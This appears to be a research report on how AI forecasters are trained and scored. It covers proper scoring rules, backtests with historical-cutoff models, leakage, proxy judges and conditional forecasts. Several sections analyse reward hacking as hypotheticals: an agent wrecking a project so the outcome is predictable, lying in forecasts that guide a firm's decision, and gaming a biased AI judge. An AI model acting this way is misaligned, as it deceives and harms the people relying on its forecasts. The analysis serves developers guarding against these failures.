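*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses a long episode of this kind, although its agents run a business rather than make forecasts. A model buys produce for a simulated wholesaler on 90 successive mornings, with up to 60 tool calls each morning, and gets one grade at the end. If it leaves some customers short, they order less in the following weeks. A model could skimp near the end, because most of the lost orders would fall outside the episode. To prevent this, the grader deducts an estimate of the orders the business will lose over the next 28 days, which accounts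 for some of what happens after the episode ends.

Long episodes also make it hard to work out which actions mattered. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs in which shortages shrank later orders. In 69 runs, the models wrote that the falling orders were connected to their own shortages, but they protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of those. This suggests that including a late consequence in the grade won't make a model respond to it, though the study tested existing models and so doesn't show what training could achieve.

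A third design uses a chain of revised forecasts of the same event. *AlphaBet* adds up Brier rewards over successive dates, and its training set has 3,965 forecasts of 1,028 events, almost four per event. If a model forecasts 0.5 in March and 0.8 in April, and the event happens, it earns −0.25 and −0.04, for a total of −0.29. Honest forecasts still earn the highest expected reward on each date, as long as the developer fixes the dates in advance and the model can't affect the event. Training on a chain can also reward a search in March for improving the forecast in April. But all the scores depend on the same outcome, so a model learns less from four forecasts of one event than from four forecasts of separate events. The developer still has to wait for that outcome, unless they use April's forecast as the target for March's.

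### When the reward favours steering the event

An honest forecaster's expected Brier score, −*q*(1 − *q*), is worst when its belief *q* is 0.5 and rises to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1. An agent that can affect the event could therefore improve its expected score by making the event more predictable.

Suppose the agent working on the product launch believes there is a 0.7 chance that the product will ship on time. Its honest forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.21. If it fixes the worst bugs and raises the chance to 0.95, the expected score improves to −0.0475. If it wrecks the project and lowers the chance to 0.05, the expected score improves by the same amount. The agent therefore does best to choose whichever takes less effort, which is usually wrecking the project.

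Rewarding attempts for beating their group's average makes this worse. Suppose four attempts at a live question share one real-world outcome. Three forecast 0.7, while the fourth wrecks the project, forecasts 0.05 and is right. The fourth scores −0.0025 and the others score −0.49, so it beats the average by 0.37. If it had instead rescued the project and correctly forecast 0.95, it would have beaten the average by only 0.07, because the others would have scored −0.09.

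Publishing a forecast can also affect the event. Suppose customers react to a forecast that their bank will suffer a run, so that the true chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.6*p* after a published forecast of *p*. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, but its expected score is −0.25. Publishing 0 makes the chance 0.2 and publishing 1 makes it 0.8, so both forecasts are false, yet each has a better expected score of −0.20. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* lists feedback between deployed forecasts and the events they describe among the problems that still need work.

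Training a model on questions whose outcomes are already settled removes its incentive to influence those outcomes. If the resolver never sees the forecasts, the model can't influence the resolver either, so it can cheat only by finding the answer instead of forecasting it.

This protection disappears if a developer trains on live questions, as *FutureWorld* does. The danger that a model will learn to steer events seems small for most such questions, since a model that only writes a probability can do little to change import tariffs. It is more serious for an agent with access to code, money or email. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback from deployed models but haven't evaluated it. Research on training forecasters has mostly used settled questions, so it provides little evidence about how readily a model would learn to steer events.

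### What training on settled questions has achieved

Turtel and colleagues started with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news articles, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model saw only articles published by the forecast date and made four attempts at each question, which they graded with a logarithmic score. They tested it on 500 similar questions and 293 from Metaculus, all with forecast dates in February 2025 or later.

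| | Untrained 32B | Median of seven untrained forecasts | Trained 32B | Untrained 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Brier penalty | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| Metaculus, calibration error | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.104 | 0.191 |
| News questions, Brier penalty | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.198 | 0.226 |
| News questions, calibration error | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.060 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size on both sets. Training improved it substantially, but from a low base. The untrained model did barely better than answering 50% to every question, which would have earned a penalty of 0.25. Some of the improvement must come from learning to give less confident answers.

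*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), a master's thesis, shows how the same approach can fail. Levy trained smaller models on resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. The models could read Wikipedia articles as they stood on the forecast date, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy had more success rewarding models for matching current market prices rather than outcomes.

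Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes and tested this explanation on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. He rewarded one small model for getting close to the right answer. For another, he treated the answer as a percentage, flipped a coin with that chance of landing heads, and rewarded the model for getting close to 100 on heads or 0 on tails. After 512 examples, the first model answered about 75% of the problems correctly and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for correct formatting, answered about 67.5% correctly. At this scale, rewarding a model based on one coin flip per problem worked no better than rewarding it only for formatting.

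Part of the trouble may lie in the algorithm. Levy's version divided each attempt's advantage over its group by the spread of scores in the group. As he acknowledges in a note added in 2026, Bereket and Leskovec had shown that this step produces overconfident forecasts, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a model's attempts cluster around *p* and the true chance is *q*. Under the Brier score, a yes pushes the forecasts up with a strength of about 2(1 − *p*), and a no pushes them down with a strength of about 2*p*. The average push is

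2*q*(1 − *p*) − 2(1 − *q*)*p* = 2(*q* − *p*)

which vanishes when *p* equals *q*. Dividing by the spread makes the two pushes equally strong, so the average becomes *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.7, that is 0.4 whatever the model currently reports, and its forecasts keep climbing towards 1. The scoring rule is strictly proper, but the update no longer is.

Levy regrets keeping the division by the spread and thinks it weakens his results on outcomes. But it doesn't obviously explain them, since overconfidence is the opposite of answering 50% every time. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the group average but didn't divide by the spread. They also used a larger model, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered.

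Training on the same questions too many times can also cause overconfidence, because each question has only one outcome and every further pass rewards the same extreme answer. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the models' forecasts drift towards 0% and 100%, and suggests stopping training early.

Other groups report success with small models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward, and reports that it matched or surpassed the accuracy of o1, then one of OpenAI's best models. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search the web during training on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and its searches fell from 3.8 per attempt to 2.25. On 265 test questions, it had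 a penalty of 0.254 and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.5, which had a penalty of 0.256. That gap is too small to rank the two on accuracy, and on an ordinary yes-or-no Brier scale both would be slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

Adding more training questions doesn't automatically improve a model. *Curating the Future* generated open-ended questions from daily news and found that training on them without filtering made its models worse, while training on a carefully filtered set improved them.

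The main limit on all this work is its short forecasting horizons. *Future-as-Label* uses horizons from days to several weeks. *AlphaBet* has a median horizon of 8 days in training and 6 days in the final test. When Turtel's group compared scoring rules, the longest horizon was 90 days.

These short horizons follow from the method. In *OracleProto*, a backtesting framework, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) formally require that the model's training text end no later than the forecast date, and that the forecast date come before the resolution date. The resolution date must also have passed, so the longest usable horizon is the time since the model's training text ended. If that text ends in January 2026, a developer working in October 2026 can use horizons of at most nine months.

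Precautions against leakage shorten the horizon further. Thinking Machines splits its questions into training and test sets by date and drops every question that was open on the dividing date. This is sensible, but a question that stays open for a year is much more likely to be dropped than one open for a week.

### Models that stop in 1913

A developer can lengthen the forecasting horizon by using a model whose training data ends much earlier. The developer could ask a model trained only on text published through 1913 whether Britain will still rule India in 1963, and score the answer immediately. A model whose data ends in 1999 could forecast events in 2009 or 2024. In principle, the developer could run thousands of such questions through the same training loop used for questions about last month's news.

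Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters, intended for historical research. They used about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library collections. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, made a series of smaller models to test financial predictions, with a cutoff at the end of every year from 1999 to 2024.

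Both kinds of model are weak by modern standards. On easy school science questions, the 1913 model got 43% right, while a modern model about half its size got 77%. Part of that gap arises because the questions assume modern science and wording. The models from He and colleagues were trained on about 70 billion tokens, roughly 1/31 as many as a small chat model from 2024. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 model's answers to that chat model's 12.6% of the time. For the 2024 version in the same series, the figure was 16.8%, so the shortage of text seems to matter more than its age.

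Weak models might still learn something about long-range forecasting, but history offers few independent tests of it. Two world wars and the end of the European empires affected almost everything we could ask a 1913 model about 1963. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, the average over *n* questions is only as reliable as an average over *n*/(1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)) unrelated ones, so a thousand questions are about as reliable as ten unrelated ones. Using models with earlier cutoffs would add more periods, but only six separate half-centuries fit between 1700 and today, and the first has much less text.

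Training a model on past events also makes them less useful for testing it. Once a developer has rewarded a model whose training text ends in 1913 for predicting that empires would fall, the model has learned something about the twentieth century, and related questions no longer give a clean test. The developer would have to test it on a later period that it has read nothing about.

Hindsight can also bias the choice of questions. Someone writing questions today for a 1913 model will think to ask about a great European war, but not about the hundreds of crises that came to nothing. Even careful short-range backtests have this problem. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on past Polymarket questions, using an archive of Reddit posts and letting the models read only posts written before the forecast date. An automated judge that knew each outcome rated how strongly the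 archive supported it, and the researchers kept the questions with strong evidence. Reading the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, but the choice of questions had made that likely. The forecast date was also only the day before each market closed.

### How much of the future leaks in

Leakage occurs when a model in a backtest has information from after the forecast date. That information can come from the model's training text or from documents it reads while forecasting, and both have proved hard to clean.

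Scans of old books can contain modern text, so Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from theirs. They report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still writes "Digitized by Google", and that a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff can correctly name the US president in 1936. Teaching a historical model to answer questions can also add modern knowledge, because the example answers usually come from modern people or chatbots. Luo and colleagues therefore built their example answers from words in the old texts, plus a short list of function words. Another team, He and colleagues, used modern examples but had GPT-4.1 discard any that might contain knowledge from after 1999.

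Luo and colleagues test for leakage by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models assign lower probability to events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model assigns about the same probability throughout. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly hold, but an average over many events can hide a few leaked facts.

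He et al. gave each of their models a list of three successive presidents and asked for the next. None named a president elected after its cutoff, but the models also missed 16 of the 83 cases they should have known. The 2016 model, for instance, answered George W. Bush where it should have named Barack Obama. A model that fails to recall facts it should know could also contain leaked facts that this test would miss.

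Telling a modern model to forget doesn't work. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites an experiment in which instructing models to ignore what they had learned left a 52% gap between their behaviour and real ignorance.

Filtering search results works better. Ma and colleagues restrict searches by date, then have a second model check each result for information from after the cutoff. Their audit found leakage in 1.37% of the remaining results. A model in their tests could read up to 20 results per question, so if leaks were independent, a model that read all 20 would have a 24% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks probably cluster, which would lower that chance, and many won't reveal the answer.

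Arunkumar and colleagues tried to measure how much models remember and how much that memory helps them. They gave seven modern open models only a calendar quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They scored each model by how often it rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Models that couldn't have known most of the answers still reached as much as 0.64, apparently by guessing from the era. The modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of the seven clearly beat a set of He and colleagues' models, each limited to text from before the quarter it was asked about. So the modern models remember, at least roughly, which years had strong growth.

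The effect on forecasts looked small. Each model read statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve, and a standard statistical model used its readings to estimate growth in the current quarter. Using readings from models that could have been trained on later events, rather than from models that couldn't, changed the accuracy of the estimates by between −0.9% and +3.4%. But with only 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9 to 13%. Leaving out 2021 turned every gain into a loss, and leaving out 2020 removed every loss. The statistical model did no better than a running average of past growth. The study therefore didn't detect an effect of leakage on growth forecasts, but it doesn't rule one out.

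Training on data from after the forecast date can even make forecasts worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that forecast stock returns from past returns, with a separate version trained on data up to the end of each year. For US returns up to twelve months ahead, versions trained on later data were less accurate than the version trained only on data available at the forecast date in 18 of 20 comparisons, probably because patterns from later years fit earlier markets poorly. When the researchers trained on returns from around the world instead, later data typically improved accuracy slightly.

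These results come from noisy numbers that a model is unlikely to remember exactly. They give little reassurance about questions such as who won an election, whose answers appear in thousands of later articles. Most long-range questions worth asking are like that. If fifty quarters were too few to show whether leakage improves forecasts, a handful of decades will certainly be too few. Anyone backtesting at that range would have to test the model's memory directly, as Arunkumar and colleagues recommend, by comparing its answers with those of models that can't know the outcome.

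## Can an earlier or noisier outcome stand in for the real one?

Backtesting gives a developer real outcomes, but only over short horizons or for weak models. To reward today's best models for forecasts about 2035, a developer needs something to score them against now. Proxy resolution means scoring a forecast against something that arrives sooner than the real outcome or is easier to observe.

The proxy may be an early indicator. If the question is whether a new cancer drug will help patients live longer over the next ten years, the scorer can check after six months whether it has shrunk their tumours. The proxy may also be a fallible judgement, as when a panel of experts or an AI judge decides whether AI has "transformed the economy". Or it may be a later forecast of the same event, such as next year's market price. Any of these can differ from the real outcome, and this can change which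 report earns the best score.

### What an uncorrected proxy rewards

Suppose an AI judge wrongly says yes for 10% of the events that didn't happen, and wrongly says no for 20% of those that did. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 chance expects the judge to say yes with probability

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

If the scorer treats the judge's verdict as the outcome, the best report is therefore 0.59.

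If *e*₀ is the chance of a wrong yes and *e*₁ the chance of a wrong no, a forecaster who gives the event probability *q* does best to report *e*₀ + (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)*q*, which here is 0.1 + 0.7*q*. A forecaster who is certain the event will happen should report 0.8, and one who puts the chance at one in a thousand should report just over 0.1. A model trained on this judge would therefore learn to overstate the probability of a catastrophe that unlikely about a hundredfold.

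Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, remove this bias with an idea from research on training with mislabelled data. Let *S* be any strictly proper rule. In the version that Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) give in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, a forecaster who reports *p* receives:

- [(1 − *e*₀) · *S*(*p*, 1) − *e*₁ · *S*(*p*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) if the judge says yes
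- [(1 − *e*₁) · *S*(*p*, 0) − *e*₀ · *S*(*p*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) if the judge says no

The table applies this surrogate scoring rule to the example. The last column gives the expected score for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7, and so expects the judge to answer yes 59% of the time.

| Rule | Report | Judge says yes | Judge says no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier | 0.59 | −0.168 | −0.348 | −0.242 |
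| Ordinary Brier | 0.70 | −0.090 | −0.490 | −0.254 |
| Surrogate Brier | 0.59 | −0.117 | −0.374 | −0.222 |
| Surrogate Brier | 0.70 | 0.024 | −0.547 | −0.210 |

The correction makes the honest report of 0.70 the best one again. The forecaster expects it to score −0.21, the same as if the scorer could see the real outcome. If the event happened, the judge says yes 80% of the time, so the report earns 0.8 × 0.024 + 0.2 × (−0.547) = −0.09 on average, which is its Brier score when the real outcome is yes. If the event didn't happen, the judge says yes 10% of the time, so the average is 0.1 × 0.024 + 0.9 × (−0.547) = −0.49, which is its Brier score when the real outcome is no.

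The corrected score is noisier, though. On questions like this one, a scorer would need about 2.4 times as many verdicts as real outcomes to measure a forecaster's average score equally well. If the judge were wrong 40% of the time in both directions, the scorer would need about 30 times as many. If *e*₀ and *e*₁ add to 1, the verdict is unrelated to the outcome and the formula divides by zero.

### Where the error rates come from

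The correction works only if the error rates are right. If the scorer assumes the judge above is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, a forecaster who believes 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.61.

A developer can measure an AI judge's error rates on questions that have already resolved, and doctors can check how often older drugs shrank tumours without prolonging lives. But suppose a scorer uses the sea level in 2040 as a proxy for whether the sea will be a metre higher by 2100. Nobody has seen how often a fast rise by 2040 leads to a one-metre rise by 2100, so the proxy's error rates would themselves be forecasts about 2100.

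*Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a project to elicit confidence in scientific claims, calls finding a proxy with known error rates "the remaining challenge". It estimates these rates from the forecasters' own answers to many questions. Suppose three people answer each question, with the same error rates and independent mistakes. The scorer can count how often one person says yes, how often a pair both do, and how often all three do. That gives three equations for three unknowns: *e*₀, *e*₁ and the share of questions whose true answer is yes. The equations have a second solution in which every true yes and no is swapped, so the scorer must also know which true answer is more common. If all three people trust the same mistaken newspaper, the estimated error rates will be too low.

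The error rates also mustn't depend on the forecaster. If the judge reads the forecast before ruling, a forecast of 0.9 might raise the chance of a wrong yes from 10% to 40%. A forecaster who believes 0.7 would then expect a surrogate score of −0.15 for reporting 0.9, which is higher than the −0.21 it would expect for reporting its true belief of 0.7. The scorer can prevent this by hiding the forecast from the judge.

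It is harder to stop the forecaster from knowing something about the proxy that the error rates leave out. Suppose a forecaster gives a cancer drug only a 0.3 chance of prolonging life, but knows that drugs of this type shrink tumours 95% of the time. If it is scored on tumour shrinkage, it expects the best score from reporting 0.95 under the ordinary Brier score and 1 under the surrogate one. The correction moves the report further from 0.3 because it assumes that drugs of this type shrink tumours at the usual rates, both when they prolong life and when they don't.

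### Scoring against the crowd

A scorer without a judge can score forecasts against the forecasters' combined opinion. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, give the example of whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Their rule replaces the outcome with a proxy probability *t*, so a forecast *p* scores 1 − (*p* − *t*)², where the 1 keeps the score from going negative.

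The best report under this rule is the average value the forecaster expects *t* to take. The rule is therefore strictly proper only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true probability. Individual proxy values can still be far from that probability. For example, if the true probability is 0.7, a proxy that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 is unbiased.

The average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, so Witkowski and colleagues pushed it away from 50%. Their "extremised mean" turns an average of *m* into *m*²/(*m*² + (1 − *m*)²), so 0.6 becomes 0.69 and 0.7 becomes 0.84. They tested it on 426 forecasters and 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting project for US intelligence. They report that scoring forecasters against this mean was competitive with scoring them against real outcomes when there were few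 questions, probably because luck affects a single outcome more than it affects a crowd's probability.

A crowd can still be wrong in a predictable direction. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but expects the extremised mean to be 0.84 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.84. Witkowski and colleagues concede that any such proxy will be slightly biased in practice, but think forecasters are unlikely to know how it is biased. A language model wouldn't need to know, because training would push it towards whatever reports scored well.

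Wang and colleagues tested surrogate and proxy scoring on 14 sets of human forecasts. They scored every forecaster without using the outcomes, averaged the forecasts of the top 10% (or the top ten people, if that was more), and compared those averages with what happened. Their proxy was a statistical model's estimate of the answers, which worked better than the other aggregates they tried. Their penalties are twice as large as those elsewhere in this report, so always answering 50% gets a penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

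| Forecast | Mean of 14 sets | A set where the majority was right 92% of the time | A set where the majority was right 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.290 | 0.174 | 0.473 |
| Extremised average of everyone | 0.317 | 0.080 | 0.663 |
| Average of the top forecasters by surrogate score | 0.225 | 0.079 | 0.522 |
| Average of the top forecasters by proxy score | 0.230 | 0.065 | 0.536 |

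Under either rule, the selected forecasters did significantly better than the plain average on eight sets and significantly worse on one. On the set in the last column, they did worse than always answering 50%. Selecting by surrogate score can still help when the majority is often wrong. It cut the penalty from 0.452 to 0.359 on another set, where the majority was right only 58% of the time.

This is good evidence that a proxy can identify accurate forecasters, but weak evidence about honesty, because Wang and colleagues calculated the scores afterwards and didn't use them to reward anyone. Lehmann describes two experiments on incentives. In one, proxy scoring and the Brier score improved people's forecasts of unlikely events by about the same amount, compared with simply asking for forecasts. In the other, people predicted the box-office takings of Australian films and earned more for being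 close to the median prediction. They beat random guessing, but the same people were much more accurate on other questions that the researchers scored against real outcomes, though those questions may just have been easier.

### Learning from later forecasts

A forecaster's own later forecast is an unbiased proxy, provided the forecaster is rational. Suppose a forecaster gives a treaty a 0.30 chance of coming into force by 2035, and parliament will vote on it next month. There is a 0.4 chance that parliament approves it, which would raise the forecast to 0.60, and a 0.6 chance that it doesn't, which would lower the forecast to 0.10. Next month's forecast will therefore average

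0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30

which is today's forecast. This holds for any forecaster that keeps its old evidence and updates correctly on new evidence. If it expected next month's forecast to average 0.40, it should already be forecasting 0.40.

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, moves each forecast part of the way towards the next one, and only the last forecast towards the outcome. If a model forecasts 0.5 in March and 0.8 in April, the developer can move the March forecast towards 0.8 without waiting for the event.

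Suppose a certain kind of event happens 30% of the time, but a model gives it a 90% chance both two years and one year ahead. On average over many events, each round of training moves each forecast halfway to its target.

| | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After one round | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| After two rounds | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| After three rounds | 0.375 | 0.60 |

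The two-year forecast starts to improve only after the one-year forecast has, and both end up at 0.3. The method can help a developer get more use from the outcomes it has, because once the one-year forecasts are good, training a two-year forecast takes only one year of waiting.

If no event of this kind has ever resolved, both forecasts stay at 0.9 because each already matches its target. Two forecasts of 0.2 would also match their targets. For a question about 2100, yearly updates can train a model to anticipate how its own forecasts will change, but they can't show whether those forecasts are too high or too low overall. A model that supplies its own targets can therefore settle on a false belief and keep it.

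If the developer rewards both the earlier and the later forecast, training will favour ignoring the news. In the treaty example, an honest forecaster's two forecasts differ by 0.30 or 0.20, so scoring one against the other gives −0.06 on average. A model that ignores the vote and repeats 0.30 scores zero, the best possible score. The developer can avoid this problem by treating the later forecast as fixed and rewarding only the earlier one.

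A market price is a target that the model doesn't produce itself, but over long horizons it would pass on traders' bias towards 50%.

### How ForecastBench scores open questions

ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI models 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from regularly updated datasets. Under the original rule described in ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark scored a model's forecast on a market question against the crowd's forecast until the question resolved, and against the real outcome after that.

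Suppose the crowd forecast 0.36 and a model forecast 0.60. While the question stayed open, the model would have a penalty of 0.058, and a model that copied the crowd would have none. If the event then happened, the first model's penalty would rise to 0.16 and the copying model's to 0.41.

Some models copy the market forecasts in their prompts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. GPT-4.5 led the market leaderboard at the time, ahead of several newer models.

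ForecastBench now appears to leave market questions out of its scores until they resolve. Bastani and colleagues describe a newer method that adjusts each forecaster's Brier penalty for question difficulty, which it measures for market questions by the market's own Brier penalty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reviewed the main leaderboard's scoring code in August 2026. Using only resolved market questions, Dominus reproduced the published score of the superforecasters, the benchmark's expert human group, to within rounding. That match would be unlikely if open questions still counted.

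A forecaster who submits the market price from the day forecasts are due now gets an adjusted score of exactly zero, and can do better only by being closer to the outcome than that price. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the slightly older price that ForecastBench supplies with each question. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Most of these forecasters could therefore probably still learn something from market prices, but training a model to match the price gives it no reason to learn anything that traders overlook.

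Waiting for real outcomes favours questions that resolve soon. ForecastBench has included questions about dates up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that these skew towards the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out ForecastBench's limits.) Selective resolution is a problem here too. A market question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, for example, can be scored before the deadline only if someone does.

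### Training against the proxy

Error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards. Suppose an AI judge relies too much on press releases. Half of the building projects that governments announce with great publicity finish on time, but the judge rules that 90% of them do. A model that has not learned the judge's bias forecasts a probability of 0.5 that such a project will finish on time, and training on the judge's verdicts pushes that forecast towards 0.9.

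| Forecast | Expected Brier score against the judge | Expected Brier score against the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.41 |

The developer sees a large improvement while the forecasts get much worse. Surrogate scoring doesn't help. If the judge's error rates across all questions are still 10% and 20%, a forecast of 1 gets the best corrected score on these projects.

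Reinforcement learning is good at finding forecasts that a judge mistakenly scores highly, because it reinforces high-scoring attempts whatever the reason for the score. A judge who makes few mistakes on ordinary forecasts may make many more on forecasts from a model trained on that judge's scores.

An early indicator may also be easier for an agent to influence than the event itself. If next quarter's sales stand in for whether a company survives until 2036, an agent with access to the company's systems could make those sales predictable by offering heavy discounts, even if that hurt the company later.

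A developer can keep some questions with real outcomes out of training, and stop training when scores on them get worse while the proxy scores keep improving. It can also remeasure the judge's error rates on the trained model's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as running a forecaster on open questions and waiting for them to resolve, and warns that gaming can make benchmark scores a poor guide to real forecasting ability. For the cancer drug, that wait is ten years. For a question that only a judge can settle, such as whether AI has "transformed the economy", the developer can only compare the judge with a more careful one.

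## How can conditional and counterfactual forecasts be scored?

A question about what a national carbon tax would do to US emissions never resolves if the tax isn't adopted. The standard rule is to score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. Otherwise the scorer voids the forecast, and the forecaster gets a score of zero whatever it predicted.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.2 chance that the tax passes, and a 0.3 chance that emissions will fall by a fifth if it does. Its expected Brier score is 0.2 × −0.21 = −0.042 for reporting 0.3, and 0.2 × −0.25 = −0.05 for reporting 0.5. More generally, if the condition has probability *c* and the forecaster's belief is *q*, a report of *p* has an expected score of

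*c* · [−*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²]

As long as the report can't change *c*, the best report is *q*, for the same reason that honest reporting is still best when a lottery picks which forecasts to score. The same holds for any other strictly proper rule.

But the penalty for a bad report shrinks as *c* does. The penalty for reporting 0.9 instead of 0.3 is 0.072 points if the tax has a 20% chance of passing, 0.0036 if it has a 1% chance, and zero if it can't pass. A forecaster therefore has little reason to think hard about unlikely conditions, and none to think about counterfactuals, whose conditions have already failed.

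### Conditional probability and causal effect

An honest conditional forecast may not answer a policy-maker's question, even when the condition is likely. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and governments are much more likely to impose a mask mandate if it is severe.

| Epidemic | Chance of a mandate | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
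| Mild | 10% | 20,000 | 16,000 |

The mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in either case. But if a forecaster learns only that there is a mandate, it should conclude that the epidemic is probably severe. Its expected number of deaths given a mandate is

0.9 × 80,000 + 0.1 × 16,000 = 73,600

and its expected number given no mandate is

0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 20,000 = 28,000

A policy-maker who compared these two forecasts would think that the mandate causes 45,600 extra deaths, even though imposing it in every epidemic, rather than never, would reduce average deaths from 60,000 to 48,000.

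Severity affects both the decision and the number of deaths, so the two are correlated for reasons unrelated to the effect of masks. Statisticians call this confounding. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* retells the mask example from Karger and colleagues, who used it to argue against relying on conditional prediction markets. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) point out that a health measure may only be politically feasible once mortality is high, so a market could forecast more deaths with the measure than without it, even if the measure works.

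A strictly proper score requires this rather than correcting for it. In the example above, the mandate never changes whether more than 50,000 people die, because a severe epidemic passes that number with or without a mandate and a mild one never does. Yet the best reports are 0.9 given a mandate and 0.1 given none. The formula for selective resolution gives the same result, since the forecaster starts from a belief of 0.5 and the scorer scores the mandate question in 90% of the cases where the answer is yes and in 10% of those where it is no.

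Adding the confounder to the condition can bring the forecasts closer to the causal effect. A forecaster could estimate deaths in a severe epidemic with a mandate and in a severe epidemic without one. The honest answers are 80,000 and 100,000, and the difference is the mandate's effect in a severe epidemic. But whoever writes the questions has to think of everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and each extra condition makes a forecast less likely to be scored. For example, only one epidemic in twenty would be both mild and followed by a mandate.

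### When the forecast guides the decision

People usually ask for conditional forecasts because they intend to act on them, so the forecast changes the chance that its condition comes true.

Suppose a firm asks an AI system how likely each of two products is to succeed, and launches whichever has the higher forecast. The system believes that product A has a 0.5 chance and product B a 0.25 chance. If it reports those beliefs, the firm launches A, and the system expects a Brier score of −0.25. If it lowers its forecast for A to 0.2, the firm launches B, and the system expects a better score, −0.19. The firm ends up with the worse product, and because it never launches A, it never discovers that the forecast for A was false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives these numbers, adapted from Othman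 and Sandholm (2010).

Lying improves the system's expected score here because B's result is easier to predict. If there were also a hopeless product with a 0.01 chance of success, the system would do even better by reporting zero for A and B. The firm would launch the hopeless product, and the system's expected score would be −0.0099. If the firm were willing to launch nothing, the system's best strategy would be to forecast that every product will fail. Its forecasts would then be voided and score zero, which is better than the negative expected score of an honest forecast of A or B.

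A crowd of experts can have the same problem. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each option, the decision-maker picks one option, and the forecasts for the others are void. Each expert is paid the score of their forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so they earn money only by improving on the previous forecast.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns zero because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. But if the expert also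 claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast (on a scale twice as large as the Brier score above).

### Trying every option some of the time

Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy in a decision market if the decision-maker always takes the best-looking option. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues make honesty the best strategy by requiring that every option have some chance of being chosen and dividing the score for the chosen option by the chance it had.

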